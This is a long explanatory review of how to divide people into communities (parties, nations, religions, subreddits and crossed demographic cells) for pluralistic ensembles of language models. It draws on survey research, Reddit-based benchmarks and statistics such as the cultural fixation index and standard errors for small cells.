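Such combinations are common. Since Philip Converse's work in the 1960s, political scientists have found that most citizens form their views issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is concentrated among people who follow politics closely. Simulated partisans are much more uniform. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found in its tests that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones.

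Partisan text probably makes this worse, because the most consistent groups are also the most interested in political talk. Pew Research Center's *How voting, political participation and news sources differ across political typology groups* (2026) finds that 38% to 49% of people in the two most conservative and two most liberal groups are very or extremely interested in discussing politics with people who agree with them, compared with at most 29% in the other five groups. The four most conservative and most liberal groups make up only 44% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats. CommunityLM's selection of users with one-sided feeds probably favoured these groups further, although the users' ideology was not measured.

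Turnout in 2024 followed a similar pattern, from 83% of the No Apologies Right to 32% of the Tuned-Out Middle. Weights based on votes or party registration therefore give too little influence to less engaged people. Counting non-voters by the party they lean towards would include them, but these leanings can change quickly. *Non-voters lean Democratic again* (2026) reports from Pew data that non-voters favoured Republicans by four points in 2024 and Democrats by twelve points in 2026. If they shared their parties' views on abortion, an ensemble for non-voters would move from 59% to 63% support for legal abortion even if neither party's voice changed.

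Many people who lean towards a party are also only weakly attached to it. Pew Research Center's *How the political typology groups feel about the Republican and Democratic parties* (2026) reports that a quarter of Americans feel neither party represents them well, including 39% of the Left-Out Left, a mostly Democratic group.

A centrist voice added to an ensemble may not reach the final answer. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave language models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise, and centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries. An Overton ensemble relies on the same kind of summary. However, *Modular Pluralism* found no significant difference in how well its main models covered comments from the three leanings, so designers need to check coverage for each model.

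### Systems with several parties

In most European countries, an ensemble of parties has to represent more than two, and some of them have little text to train on. *ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned models on British parliamentary speeches, of which 58.9% came from Conservatives, 24.3% from Labour, and the remaining 17% from all other parties. How well the models matched a party depended mainly on the amount of text and the party's ideological coherence, though the differences in difficulty between parties were not statistically significant.

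Parliamentary text also reflects a party's role. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026), which covers speeches from 1996 to 2018, supports an earlier finding that parties use different rhetoric in government and in opposition. A model trained on a party's years in opposition could therefore sound unlike the party once it governs, even if its supporters' values have not changed.

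Members of the European Parliament can be divided by national party or, more coarsely, by the European group that unites similar parties. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, prompted language models to vote as each of 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. Their best system scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while always predicting the most common vote scored 0.666. A smaller model scored 0.681 when given only a member's name, 0.722 when also given the national party, and 0.718 when given the European group instead of the party. The finer division, by national party, thus had almost no advantage, at least for professional politicians, who face pressure to vote with their group.

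The predictions were best for centre-left, liberal and green groups and worst for those at both ends of the spectrum. But distance from the centre does not always predict how well models handle a party. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that models translated speeches by the traditional left and right better than those by the radical left and far right, but also translated the Greens' speeches badly.

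Kreutner and colleagues' best system also almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6% of the real votes and came mostly from opposition groups. A model that predicts only votes for or against a proposal leaves out a position these parties regularly take.

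## Nations, world regions and religions

Most political parties operate in a single country, so an ensemble for a worldwide audience needs another way to divide people. Researchers usually choose nations. Wu and Bodhwani counted 17 entries that used a country or region, 14 that used a smaller subgroup and 7 that used an undivided population. Religion is the obvious alternative, because the large faiths have followers in many countries.

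The preference for nations is partly practical. The World Values Survey and Pew's international polls draw a separate sample in each country, so national response distributions are easy to obtain, and censuses supply the weights. There is also reason to expect people in the same country to agree on some things. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, point out that school systems, media and political institutions have mostly been national, but that many borders cut across older communities. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

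The standard test of national opinions in language models is GlobalOpinionQA, whose original version has 2,556 questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, score the similarity between a model and a country as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer probabilities and the country's response distribution, averaged over n questions:

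S = (1/n) Σ (1 − JSD(P_model, P_country))

By this measure, the Anthropic model the team tested was closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The team concedes that national figures hide the variety of opinion within a country. The measure still keeps the share of people who gave each answer to a question, but not who those people were.

### How much people differ within countries

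A single national voice works well if a country's people resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. Taras and colleagues checked both conditions with 558 studies that used social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 1980 framework. It ranks countries on four kinds of values: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness (which he called masculinity) and discomfort with uncertainty. Differences between 32 countries and country groups accounted for only 16% to 21% of the variance, depending on the value. The rest lay within countries, which is the source of the often-cited 80% figure.

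That figure, however, describes the averages of study samples, such as a class of students or a group of managers, rather than individual people. As with Robinson's census divisions, averaging makes the groups look more distinct. For example, the variance might be 5 between countries, 20 between samples from the same country and 95 between individuals from the same country. Countries would then account for 20% of the variance among samples (5 out of 25) but only 5% among individuals (5 out of 100).

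Estimates from individual answers are much lower. Hofstede reported that nationality explained 4.2% of the variance in his survey, and Taras and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of his data that found between 1% and 7%. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) reports 1.2% from a review of cross-national research on individualism and collectivism. These numbers probably understate stable differences between countries, because careless or inconsistent answers count as variation within a country.

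The share also depends heavily on the question. In Pew's abortion figures for Sweden, France, Japan, India and Nigeria, 44% of the variance lies between countries if each country counts equally. These five are not a typical sample, because their laws and histories differ so much. Still, an ensemble that answers questions about abortion could gain much more from national voices than one that answers questions about work.

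Taras and colleagues also asked whether other divisions explain differences in values better than nations do. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power, far more than the 32 countries did. Countries accounted for more of the variance in masculinity (18.5% against 12.8%), although having more groups gave them an advantage. The team then used a statistical procedure to group samples with similar values, which produced between four and eight clusters, depending on the value. The four clusters for individualism followed personal and national wealth, not geography, which is a reason to doubt that a world region makes a good community.

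Other data support dividing communities by nation. *A New Way to Look at the Data* measures how many responses groups share when people are divided by gender, age, education, income, country or religious denomination. The average was 93 out of 100, so all the groups overlapped heavily, but countries were less alike than groups of the other kinds. The paper explicitly disputes the idea that socioeconomic status divides people more than nationality does. Part of the conflict with Taras and colleagues may arise because they used sample averages, which treat the students or managers in a study as a uniform block. The groups in *A New Way to Look at the Data* differed most in their moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters, the kind of question for which designers build pluralistic ensembles.

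### The cultural fixation index

Two countries can have the same average and still differ in how much their people disagree. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's scale of individualism, for instance, but beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, therefore compare whole response distributions. They adapt the fixation index, with which biologists measure the genetic distance between populations, and treat survey questions as locations in the genome and answers as gene variants. The result is the cultural fixation index, or CFst:

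CFst = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the average chance for two people from the same group. The index is 0 when the groups have identical distributions of answers, and 1 when everyone within each group agrees and the two groups give opposite answers.

Legal abortion has 59% support in India and 8% in Nigeria. If the two countries are weighted equally, average support is 33.5%, so two people drawn at random from the combined population disagree with probability 2 × 0.335 × 0.665, or 0.446. Two Indians disagree with probability 0.484 and two Nigerians with probability 0.147, which average 0.316. CFst is therefore (0.446 − 0.316) / 0.446, or about 0.29. For a yes-or-no question, CFst equals the share of variance that lies between the groups, so figures for nations and parties are directly comparable.

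| Two groups of equal weight | Support for legal abortion | CFst |
|---|---|---|
| France and Sweden | 87% and 95% | 0.02 |
| US Republicans and Democrats | 36% and 84% | 0.24 |
| India and Nigeria | 59% and 8% | 0.29 |
| Sweden and Nigeria | 95% and 8% | 0.76 |

On this issue, the two American parties are almost as far apart as India and Nigeria, and twelve times as far apart as France and Sweden by the index. (Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that the scale is not linear, so ratios of this kind are only a rough guide.)

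For a question with several options, the formula becomes:

CFst = Σ var(p_k) / Σ p̄_k(1 − p̄_k)

Here p_k is the share of a group that chooses option k, p̄_k is the average of that share across groups, and var(p_k) is its variance between groups. The divisor used to calculate the variance is worth checking before implementing the index. The manuscript's formula uses the number of groups minus one, which gives an index of 2 for two groups in total disagreement. Using the number of groups gives 1, which matches the manuscript's example. For a whole survey, researchers average the index over the questions.

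Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* uses their results for the home countries of business students, which were at distances of 0.025 to 0.192 from the United States. Even at 0.192, about four-fifths of the disagreement on an average question would be between people from the same country. Regions within a country can also differ more than some nations do. According to *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, the same work found values of up to 0.12 within a single country, well above the distance between the United States and the countries most like it. American regions were relatively similar, so dividing Americans by region would probably add less than dividing them by party.

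### Coreligionists in different countries

White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, used CFst to test whether religions are cultural groups in their own right. They grouped 243,118 World Values Survey respondents from 88 countries by country, religious tradition and strength of commitment, then measured the distances between the groups based on their answers. The questions covered politics, money, child-rearing and law as well as faith.

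People who shared both a religious tradition and a level of commitment were more alike than people who did not, within and across countries. This held without the overtly religious questions, and also with controls for demographic traits, geographic and linguistic distance, and government restrictions on religion. In UBC Psychology's *Q&A*, White gave the example of Buddhists in Thailand and China, who have some values in common despite the differences between the two countries.

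Still, Norenzayan said in the same interview that people in different countries differed culturally much more than people of different religions. *Nations Versus Religions* (2014) compares the answers of 121 religious groups in 56 nations to 16 questions about personal values and child-rearing, and finds that nations have a much stronger influence than global religions. In *Do religions account for important cultural differences?*, Minkov and Kaasa (2022) sorted 100 religious groups in 27 African countries by their views on gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners, government and religion in politics. Ninety-nine of the groups clustered with other groups from their own country. No cluster united followers of one religion from different countries, and Muslims were not generally more conservative than others, though they were marginally less in favour of gender equality.

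Minkov and Kaasa call the effect of religion negligible, but this need not contradict White and colleagues, because clustering can hide a small, consistent effect. If Christians supported a policy at 70% in one country and 30% in another, and Muslims at 65% and 25%, Muslims would be five points less supportive in both countries, yet any sensible clustering would put each country's Christians and Muslims together. White and colleagues could detect such a pattern because they measured distances between groups. Africa also has few followers of religions outside the Abrahamic family (Judaism, Christianity and Islam), as Minkov and Kaasa acknowledge, so their result provides little evidence about Hindus or Buddhists.

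Both findings suggest dividing an ensemble first by nation and then by religion. One model for the world's Muslims and another for its Christians would each average over countries that disagree, while a single model for a nation would miss smaller but real differences between its religious communities.

### When religion is the better unit

The evidence is against using global religious voices even for questions about religion itself. In *Religion and global cultural diversity*, Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues used surveys of up to 640,110 people in 117 countries to find which values differ most between countries. They compared the importance of religion with that of family, friends, leisure, politics and work, and made similar comparisons for the qualities that people want children to learn and the organisations they join. The religious items varied most between countries, even among people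 of the same denomination. A Catholic voice without a country would therefore be least reliable on how much religion matters in life. The pattern also held among countries on the same continent, so a voice for a whole continent would blur the same differences.

Religion is more useful for dividing people within a country. *A Threat to the Occident?* compares Muslim immigrants with Christian and non-religious natives in four Western European countries. In all four, Muslims valued tradition, conformity and security most, followed by Christians and then non-religious people. The gap for Muslims was especially large in Sweden and somewhat smaller in France and Belgium. Because the Muslims were immigrants and the others were natives, some of the difference may come from migration or from the immigrants' countries of origin, but a single model for Sweden would miss the difference whatever its cause.

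In some countries, nationality and religion are hard to separate. Pew Research Center's *How important is following a specific religion to national belonging?* (2025) covers 36 countries. In the middle-income ones, large shares of people consider belonging to the historically predominant religion very important to truly sharing the national identity. A persona defined only by such a country's name may represent the majority faith by default, so the case for giving religious minorities there their own personas is particularly strong.

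A global model of a religion is still useful for steering, because a user may ask for a Buddhist view without naming a country. The results of White and colleagues suggest that such a request is meaningful to some extent. As with a political party, though, describing the disagreements is safer than giving one confident position.

Dividing nations by religion also produces few communities compared with crossing traits. The 121 groups in *Nations Versus Religions* average about two per country, and the 100 African groups average nearly four. Splitting each group into more and less observant members would double these numbers.

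### What a religious label leaves out

Observance is the first thing to add to a religious label. White and colleagues found that religious affiliation and commitment jointly predict values. People who rarely attend services and do not consider themselves religious resembled one another across countries and differed from the highly religious, which White described as evidence of a global secular culture. A Christian who seldom practises may therefore be closer to non-religious people than to devout Christians, and a persona prompt that includes only the label "Christian" does not specify how observant the person is.

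Describing a persona as "devout" does not imply the same attitudes everywhere, though. PsyPost's *New study highlights the role of cultural variations* reports research in which religious people tended to score higher on sexism and anti-gay sentiment, but mainly in Western cultures. The relationship was often absent in countries and regions with more collectivist and hierarchical cultures. A designer who observed this pattern in Belgium and wrote it into every devout persona would be wrong in many other places.

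The right number of religions is also unclear. Norenzayan and White's team found that followers of Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and Hinduism had quite similar values and differed from followers of small local traditions, such as ancestor worship. An ensemble with one model for each of these five religions could therefore contain five fairly similar models and leave out the believers whose values differ most. However, *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, a summary by the London School of Economics, reports that Christians, Jews and Buddhists were close to non-religious people on many dimensions, while Hindus and Druze were far from them. Within a religion, the distances between denominations reflected their shared history, so merging two churches with a recent common origin should lose less than merging two that separated long ago.

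Some people do not fit the category of religion. Most Japanese people buy amulets, believe in spirits or ancestors and pray at shrines for good luck, but tell pollsters that they are not religious, according to *Cross-national variation in faith sharing across religious traditions*. The Japanese word for religion dates from the nineteenth century, as a response to Christian missions, and originally excluded Shinto and folk practices. Many people also take part in the rituals of several traditions without belonging to any. A survey question that asks for one affiliation would group much of Japan with European atheists as non-religious. Religious identities are clearer in Hong Kong, where a quarter of the population is Christian and many people attended Christian schools.

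Official doctrine is a tempting shortcut to a group's views because it is easier to look up than a poll of the group's members. Durmus and colleagues found an example of this shortcut in a language model's response to a question about how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The response was that most Russians would consider it morally unacceptable, and the reasons given were traditional family values and the prohibition in Orthodox Christian morality.

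| Answer | Model, no country | Model, as a Russian | Survey in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally unacceptable | 0.8% | 73.9% | about 31% |
| Morally acceptable | not reported | 0.5% | 42.1% |

The model stated the doctrine correctly, but at least 43% of its answers would have to change to match the Russian survey. Americans chose "unacceptable" as often as Russians did, so its answers also showed a false difference between the two countries, a common fault in simulations of nationalities. The survey total does not show how many Orthodox Russians consider such sex unacceptable, but it does limit how many could. If they made up 70% of respondents, at most 44% of them could have chosen "unacceptable", even if nobody else did, and a persona that condemned such sex on their behalf would contradict most of them.

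### Countries, languages and faiths in language models

Models can also leave religious views out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) studied 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests from a set of 60 and picked the best of four responses to each. One response was a standard answer from a Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. Most of the requests concerned one of two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional, often religious, values versus secular ones, and physical and economic security versus self-expression. For example, a chatbot could offer someone struggling with a loss the support of faith or a secular reminder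 that healing takes time.

In all five countries, people's average choices centred on the balanced response, but substantial numbers fell into each of the four combinations of values. Chance explains some of this spread. Each person saw about 14 requests on the two contrasts, or seven on each if evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three selected responses would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. Random choices would not explain the results for 21 language models, almost all of whose scores fell into the secular, self-expressive combination when they answered the same requests in English.

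Zhang and colleagues calculated that the models' scores align with the preferences of 41% of people. They counted people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both contrasts. The other 59% were more traditional or more concerned with security than any model's average. The scoring relied on GPT-4o as a judge, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

This affects how an ensemble can learn about its communities. Developers often train models on people's choices among several outputs. If none of the outputs is religious, devout and secular people will tend to choose alike, and their community models will be much the same. Across the 21 models, a set of four independently generated responses contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the team asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, and training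 on such sets made models better at learning each of the four values. Together with the Russian example, this suggests that models may omit religious people unless prompted for diverse values, and that prompted models may portray them as too orthodox.

Changing the language of the question is a weak substitute for specifying a community. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of speakers of those languages. Its answers in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Naming the country worked better on their similarity measure, though it can fail badly on a single item, as it did on the question about sex. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, which did respond to language, but unevenly. The models' answers leaned less towards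 secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some models' answers shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi.

Even a model that responded perfectly to language could not use it to distinguish Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, which share English. India presents the reverse problem because it has many languages. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that country, language, values and practices are not interchangeable proxies for culture, and that only observing people can establish what a community prefers.

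Zhang and colleagues collected such observations in a separate dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons of model responses from the more varied sets, made by people in the same five countries. The samples were balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and people explained their choice in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and many took part in several conversations. Researchers can therefore group the same people by country, by age or by the pattern of their choices, and see which division predicts preferences best. They cannot yet do this for much of the world, since the dataset covers no country in Africa or East Asia and none with a Muslim majority.

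## Online communities and subcultures

Members of an online forum choose to join it, whereas a pollster can assign anyone to a party, a nation or a religion. Most research on such communities uses Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and customs. Users vote posts and comments up or down, so a subreddit provides a large amount of text and a record of which text its readers liked.

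Subreddit data can separate groups that share the same demographic traits. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History attract similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources. No census counts the members of r/personalfinance, and one person can take part in dozens of subreddits, so an ensemble of subreddits has no population shares to use as natural weights.

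### Learning a community's preferences

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models on votes from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Because earlier comments have more time to collect votes, the team counted one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still had at least twice as many upvotes. This produced 1.37 million training pairs.

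For each of the five subjects, the team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on preferred comments, then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The only change from the usual procedure was to put the subreddit's name before the question. Each model learned p(y | x, r), the probability of answer y to question x in subreddit r, instead of a single p(y | x) for everyone, so five models could serve 187 communities.

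GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. It preferred answers from the model trained with subreddit names over answers from one trained without them in 55% of cases for gender and sexuality and 62% for history, with the other subjects in between. Giving the model a random subreddit's name made its answers worse, especially in politics, where they won only 41% of comparisons with answers written for the right subreddit.

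Human judges preferred the model with names by 46.5% to 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Some of these judgements were outsiders' guesses, since 42% of the judges were new to the subreddit they assessed and prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes.

The subreddit's name helps much less when the task is to predict real votes. Kumar and colleagues trained another model to pick the more popular of two comments, and adding the name raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. The question often reveals the subreddit, and the team found that the name helped their main model less when it did.

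*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan et al., 2026) compared training with prompting on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. The models had to distinguish the top 5% of a subreddit's comments by score from the bottom 70%. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Approach | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best prompted model (GPT-4o) | 0.62 |
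| One trained model for all 15 subreddits | 0.73 |
| A separate trained model for each subreddit | 0.74 |

With basic prompts, general-purpose models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued, often because they treated short jokes or swearing as low quality. Goyal and colleagues argue for separate community models, but their results support training on votes much more strongly than dividing the training by subreddit. Conversational context also mattered more than the community's identity. For one small fine-tuned model, adding the subreddit's name and description raised the score from 0.65 to 0.66, and adding the comment the user was replying to raised it to 0.71.

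### Steering towards opposing forums

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He et al., 2025) tests whether models can answer as a particular subreddit would. It uses 30 contrasting pairs of subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. GPT-4o read samples of comments from both sides with the subreddits' names hidden, then wrote multiple-choice questions and each side's answer. The best of 13 models chose the intended answer about 65% of the time.

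Nearly all the models did better with example answers on the same topic than with no context, although two Claude models did best with only the subreddit's name. GPT-4o wrote the examples and the questions from the same batches of comments, so part of the gain may come from reading comprehension. Diet and religion were among the easier subjects. Music and technology were harder, perhaps because music and technology communities differ more in taste than in ideology. On abortion, accuracy ranged from 28% to 81% across models.

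The paper's abstract compares the 65% with an accuracy of 81% for human experts, but the main text gives 0.815 as the Cohen's kappa between human annotators and GPT-4o's answers, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If two answers were equally common, that kappa would mean about 91% raw agreement, so the human and model figures are not comparable. The format allows only one correct answer per community, so, like CommunityLM's test, it cannot detect a model that gives every member the same opinion.

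### CommunityBench

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers far more communities, with 12,149 test items from 6,919 subreddits. That is fewer than two items per subreddit, enough to measure a model's average skill but not its knowledge of any one community. Most tasks give the model a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from the subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts and from popular comments. The answer options are real comments, four on average, that differ in popularity and emotional tone.

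| Task | Best of 17 models | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the comment the community preferred | 40.3% (DeepSeek-V3) | 29.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Predict each comment's share of support (Jensen–Shannon divergence, lower is better) | 0.113 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.246 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Identify the community from its preferences | 84.3% (GPT-4o) | 29.2% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Write a reply in the community's style (rating from pairwise contests) | 812 (DeepSeek-R1) | −509 (InternLM3-8B) |

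Random guessing among four comments would be right 25% of the time, so the best model beat chance by only about 15 percentage points on the first task. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the second task than its low divergence suggests. It picked the most popular comment only 9.6% of the time, and its ranking of the comments barely correlated with the real one. It probably gave the options similar shares, which produces a low divergence whenever a community's support is spread out. A designer who chose a community model by divergence alone could end up with one that cannot identify which view is more popular.

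The high scores for identifying communities are also misleading, because they are little evidence that a model knows what a community's members prefer. Lin and Wei repeated the task with only the text of the question and comments, leaving out how much support each comment had. They divided the new accuracy by the original one to get a leakage ratio, which is 1 if the preferences add nothing. Most models had ratios of 0.85 or more. GPT-4o's was 0.92, so it could still identify the community about 78% of the time. It may have seen the threads during training or matched the topic, as anyone could guess that a question about index funds came from a finance forum.

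More detailed profiles improved accuracy, which rose when the models received GPT-4o's summary instead of the subreddit's basic description and rose again when they received raw conversations.

Accuracy fell in subreddits with few subscribers. Lin and Wei connect this to the smaller amount of data about them. Another possible cause is that small subreddits get fewer votes, which makes the answer treated as correct less reliable. Subscriber counts are also an imperfect measure of size. Reddit stopped displaying them in September 2025 because they often reflected a subreddit's age instead of its current activity, according to Tubefilter (2025).

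Lin and Wei then studied individual survey respondents rather than subreddits. A small model fine-tuned on the Reddit preferences predicted people's answers better than a model prompted with their demographic traits. The most informative trait depended on the topic. Religion, for instance, was especially useful for questions about citizenship, and social status for questions about the role of government.

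### What an upvote measures

These studies mostly treat votes as evidence of what a community prefers. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) broadens the evidence to whatever a community accepts, engages with and allows to remain online. But votes also depend on where a comment appears and on how other people have already voted.

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) showed people 400 pairs of images from Reddit and, before revealing the scores, asked which image they preferred. The majority agreed with Reddit's ranking in 68% of pairs. Agreement rose to nearly 90% when one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its subreddit. If comments behave similarly, *VASTU*'s comparison of extremes is fairly safe, but *ComPO*'s rule is riskier because it can treat a comment with ten upvotes as preferred to one with five.

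Early votes influence later ones. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports an experiment that cast random votes on Reddit, in which a single downvote lowered a comment's final score by 37.4% on average. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) recorded the activity of 309 volunteers for a year. About half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. For 73% of the posts they voted on, participants voted before opening the post or its comments. A community profile based on the most upvoted posts may therefore reflect a small number of active voters responding to headlines.

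Another problem with *CommunityBench* is that Reddit publishes a comment's net score, upvotes minus downvotes, but not the two counts. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei infer the counts from the comment's score and the share of upvotes on the post above it. If that share is 80% and also applies to the comment, a score of 5 implies about 6.7 upvotes and 1.7 downvotes. Both comments in the example would get this estimate, although the first had 15 votes and the second had 195, almost evenly split.

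They then smooth the estimates and convert the upvotes into shares that add up to 100%. These shares have the form of a response distribution, but they do not give the share of members who hold each view. A Reddit user can upvote all four comments or none, whereas a survey respondent chooses one answer. Users may also upvote an answer because it is funny or well sourced, without agreeing with it.

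### A forum and the subculture it is named after

Even accurate votes would describe a subreddit's voters and not the wider subculture, because voters have to use Reddit, find the forum and care enough to take part. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) is based on a representative survey of 5,022 US adults. Slashdot's *New Research Finds America's Top Social Media Sites* reports that only 26% of them use Reddit, and the trade magazine JCK reports 29% for men and 23% for women.

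Selection within the subculture can matter even more. Suppose that 80% of a subculture's members are moderate and 20% are strongly committed, and that 10% of the moderates and 40% of the committed join its subreddit. The two groups are then equal in size on the forum. If committed members also vote twice as often as moderates, they cast two-thirds of the votes, though they make up only a fifth of the subculture. Collecting more text or votes from the same forum would not correct this imbalance.

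Some participants may not belong to the subculture. According to Social Media Today, Reddit says that people usually do not need to join a community to post or comment there. A forum named after a religion can therefore include critics who come to argue, and their votes count as much as believers' votes.

Values can vary widely within an online community, according to *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (2021), just as they can within parties and nations. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each subreddit has uniform preferences because Reddit does not release individual votes. Researchers therefore cannot use votes to find factions within a subreddit the way Pew used individual survey answers to find factions within the parties.

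These problems matter less for steering and Overton responses than for matching a distribution. A user who wants a reply suited to r/AskHistorians is asking about the forum itself, so its votes are relevant evidence. For an Overton response, a subreddit can supply arguments that a general survey omits, whether or not its members are typical. For matching a distribution, a designer who wants to represent people who choose not to have children could learn their arguments and vocabulary from r/Childfree, but would need a survey of such people to find out how many hold each view and how much weight to give them.

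## Intersectional cells: real differences and thin data

An ensemble can represent people's combinations of party, age, income and religion by crossing these traits. Each added trait multiplies the number of cells, which soon grows much faster than any survey can. Rennard and Xypolopoulos sort American respondents by age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6). Crossing all seven gives 21,600 cells. Their largest survey wave has 10,221 respondents, so more than half of the cells would be empty even if every respondent were in a different cell.

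The table below divides a wave of that size by adding one trait at a time. The last column gives the standard error of a 50% answer, √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), roughly the typical gap between a sample's figure and the true one.

| Traits crossed | Cells | Average respondents per cell | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 5,111 | 0.7 |
| + party | 6 | 1,704 | 1.2 |
| + age | 24 | 426 | 2.4 |
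| + religion | 120 | 85 | 5.4 |
| + income | 600 | 17 | 12.1 |
| + race | 3,600 | 2.8 | too few to use |
| + education | 21,600 | 0.5 | too few to use |

With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.6 points and the usual 95% margin is about 3 points. With 30, they are 9.1 and 18 points. If half of the thirty or so Black Republicans in a survey wave favoured legal abortion, the true figure could plausibly be from 32% to 68%.

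Real cells are often smaller than these averages. Crossing race with party gives 18 cells, which would average 568 respondents in the largest wave, but people do not spread evenly across them. Pollsters also give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, and unequal weights make estimates less precise. In the data that Rennard and Xypolopoulos use, the weights cut the effective sample size roughly in half. Thirty respondents then carry about as much information as sixteen, and the standard error rises from 9 points to nearly 13.

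### When a cell's own answers are the better guide

A designer with a small cell can use the answers of its own members or borrow the average of a larger group, such as all Republicans. Suppose that the true level of support is θ in the cell and μ in the larger group. The cell's own sample is right on average, but its squared error is typically σ²/n, where σ² = θ(1 − θ) for a yes-or-no question. The larger group's average hardly varies from sample to sample, but it misses the cell by θ − μ every time. The cell's own data are therefore the better choice when:

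(θ − μ)² > σ²/n, or equivalently n > σ²/(θ − μ)²

(If the larger group's average comes from N respondents, the right side of the first inequality becomes σ²/n − σ²/N, which makes little difference when N is much larger than n.)

A cell near 50% that differs from the larger group by 20 points needs only seven respondents to justify separate treatment. A 10-point difference requires more than 25, a 5-point difference more than 100, and a 2-point difference more than 625. In the abortion figures, conservative Republicans are 10 points below their party's average, so about 20 of them are enough. Democratic men and women are each about one point from their party's average, so a designer would need more than 1,300 of each before separate estimates were more accurate than the party-wide estimate.

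The true difference, θ, isn't known in advance, and chance tends to inflate the observed difference in a small sample. On average, the squared observed difference exceeds the squared true difference by σ²/n, so a safer rule is to require the squared observed difference to be more than 2σ²/n. In a cell of thirty respondents with a proportion near 50%, that means a gap of about 13 percentage points instead of 9.

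### How opinions combine in real people

Whether finer division is worthwhile depends on how much opinion changes when traits combine. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this with 15 waves of the American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents and between 67 and 128 questions with fixed answers, on subjects such as crime, science, religion and the economy. The researchers used individual records to calculate the response distribution of every group of at least 20 people who shared one, two or three traits. Their main purpose was to test language models, which, when given two traits, mostly behaved as if they had received only one.

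A group's steering vector, or shift, is the difference between its distribution of answers and the whole population's. For example, 34% of the population worried a lot about paying bills, 40% a little and 26% not at all. Among people earning at least $100,000, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. Their shift is −22, +3 and +19 points, which gives a total variation (TV) distance of 0.22.

Averaged over questions and groups, the TV distance from the population was 0.088 for religion, 0.080 for race, 0.071 for party and 0.039 for gender. Religion divided opinion most in the majority of waves, race in those on crime and the economy, and party only in the political ones. An ensemble that always splits by party first would often choose the wrong trait. But the ranking is less certain than it looks, because the average gives every group equal weight, regardless of size. Small samples tend to differ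 more from the population by chance, and race and religion include more small groups than gender does.

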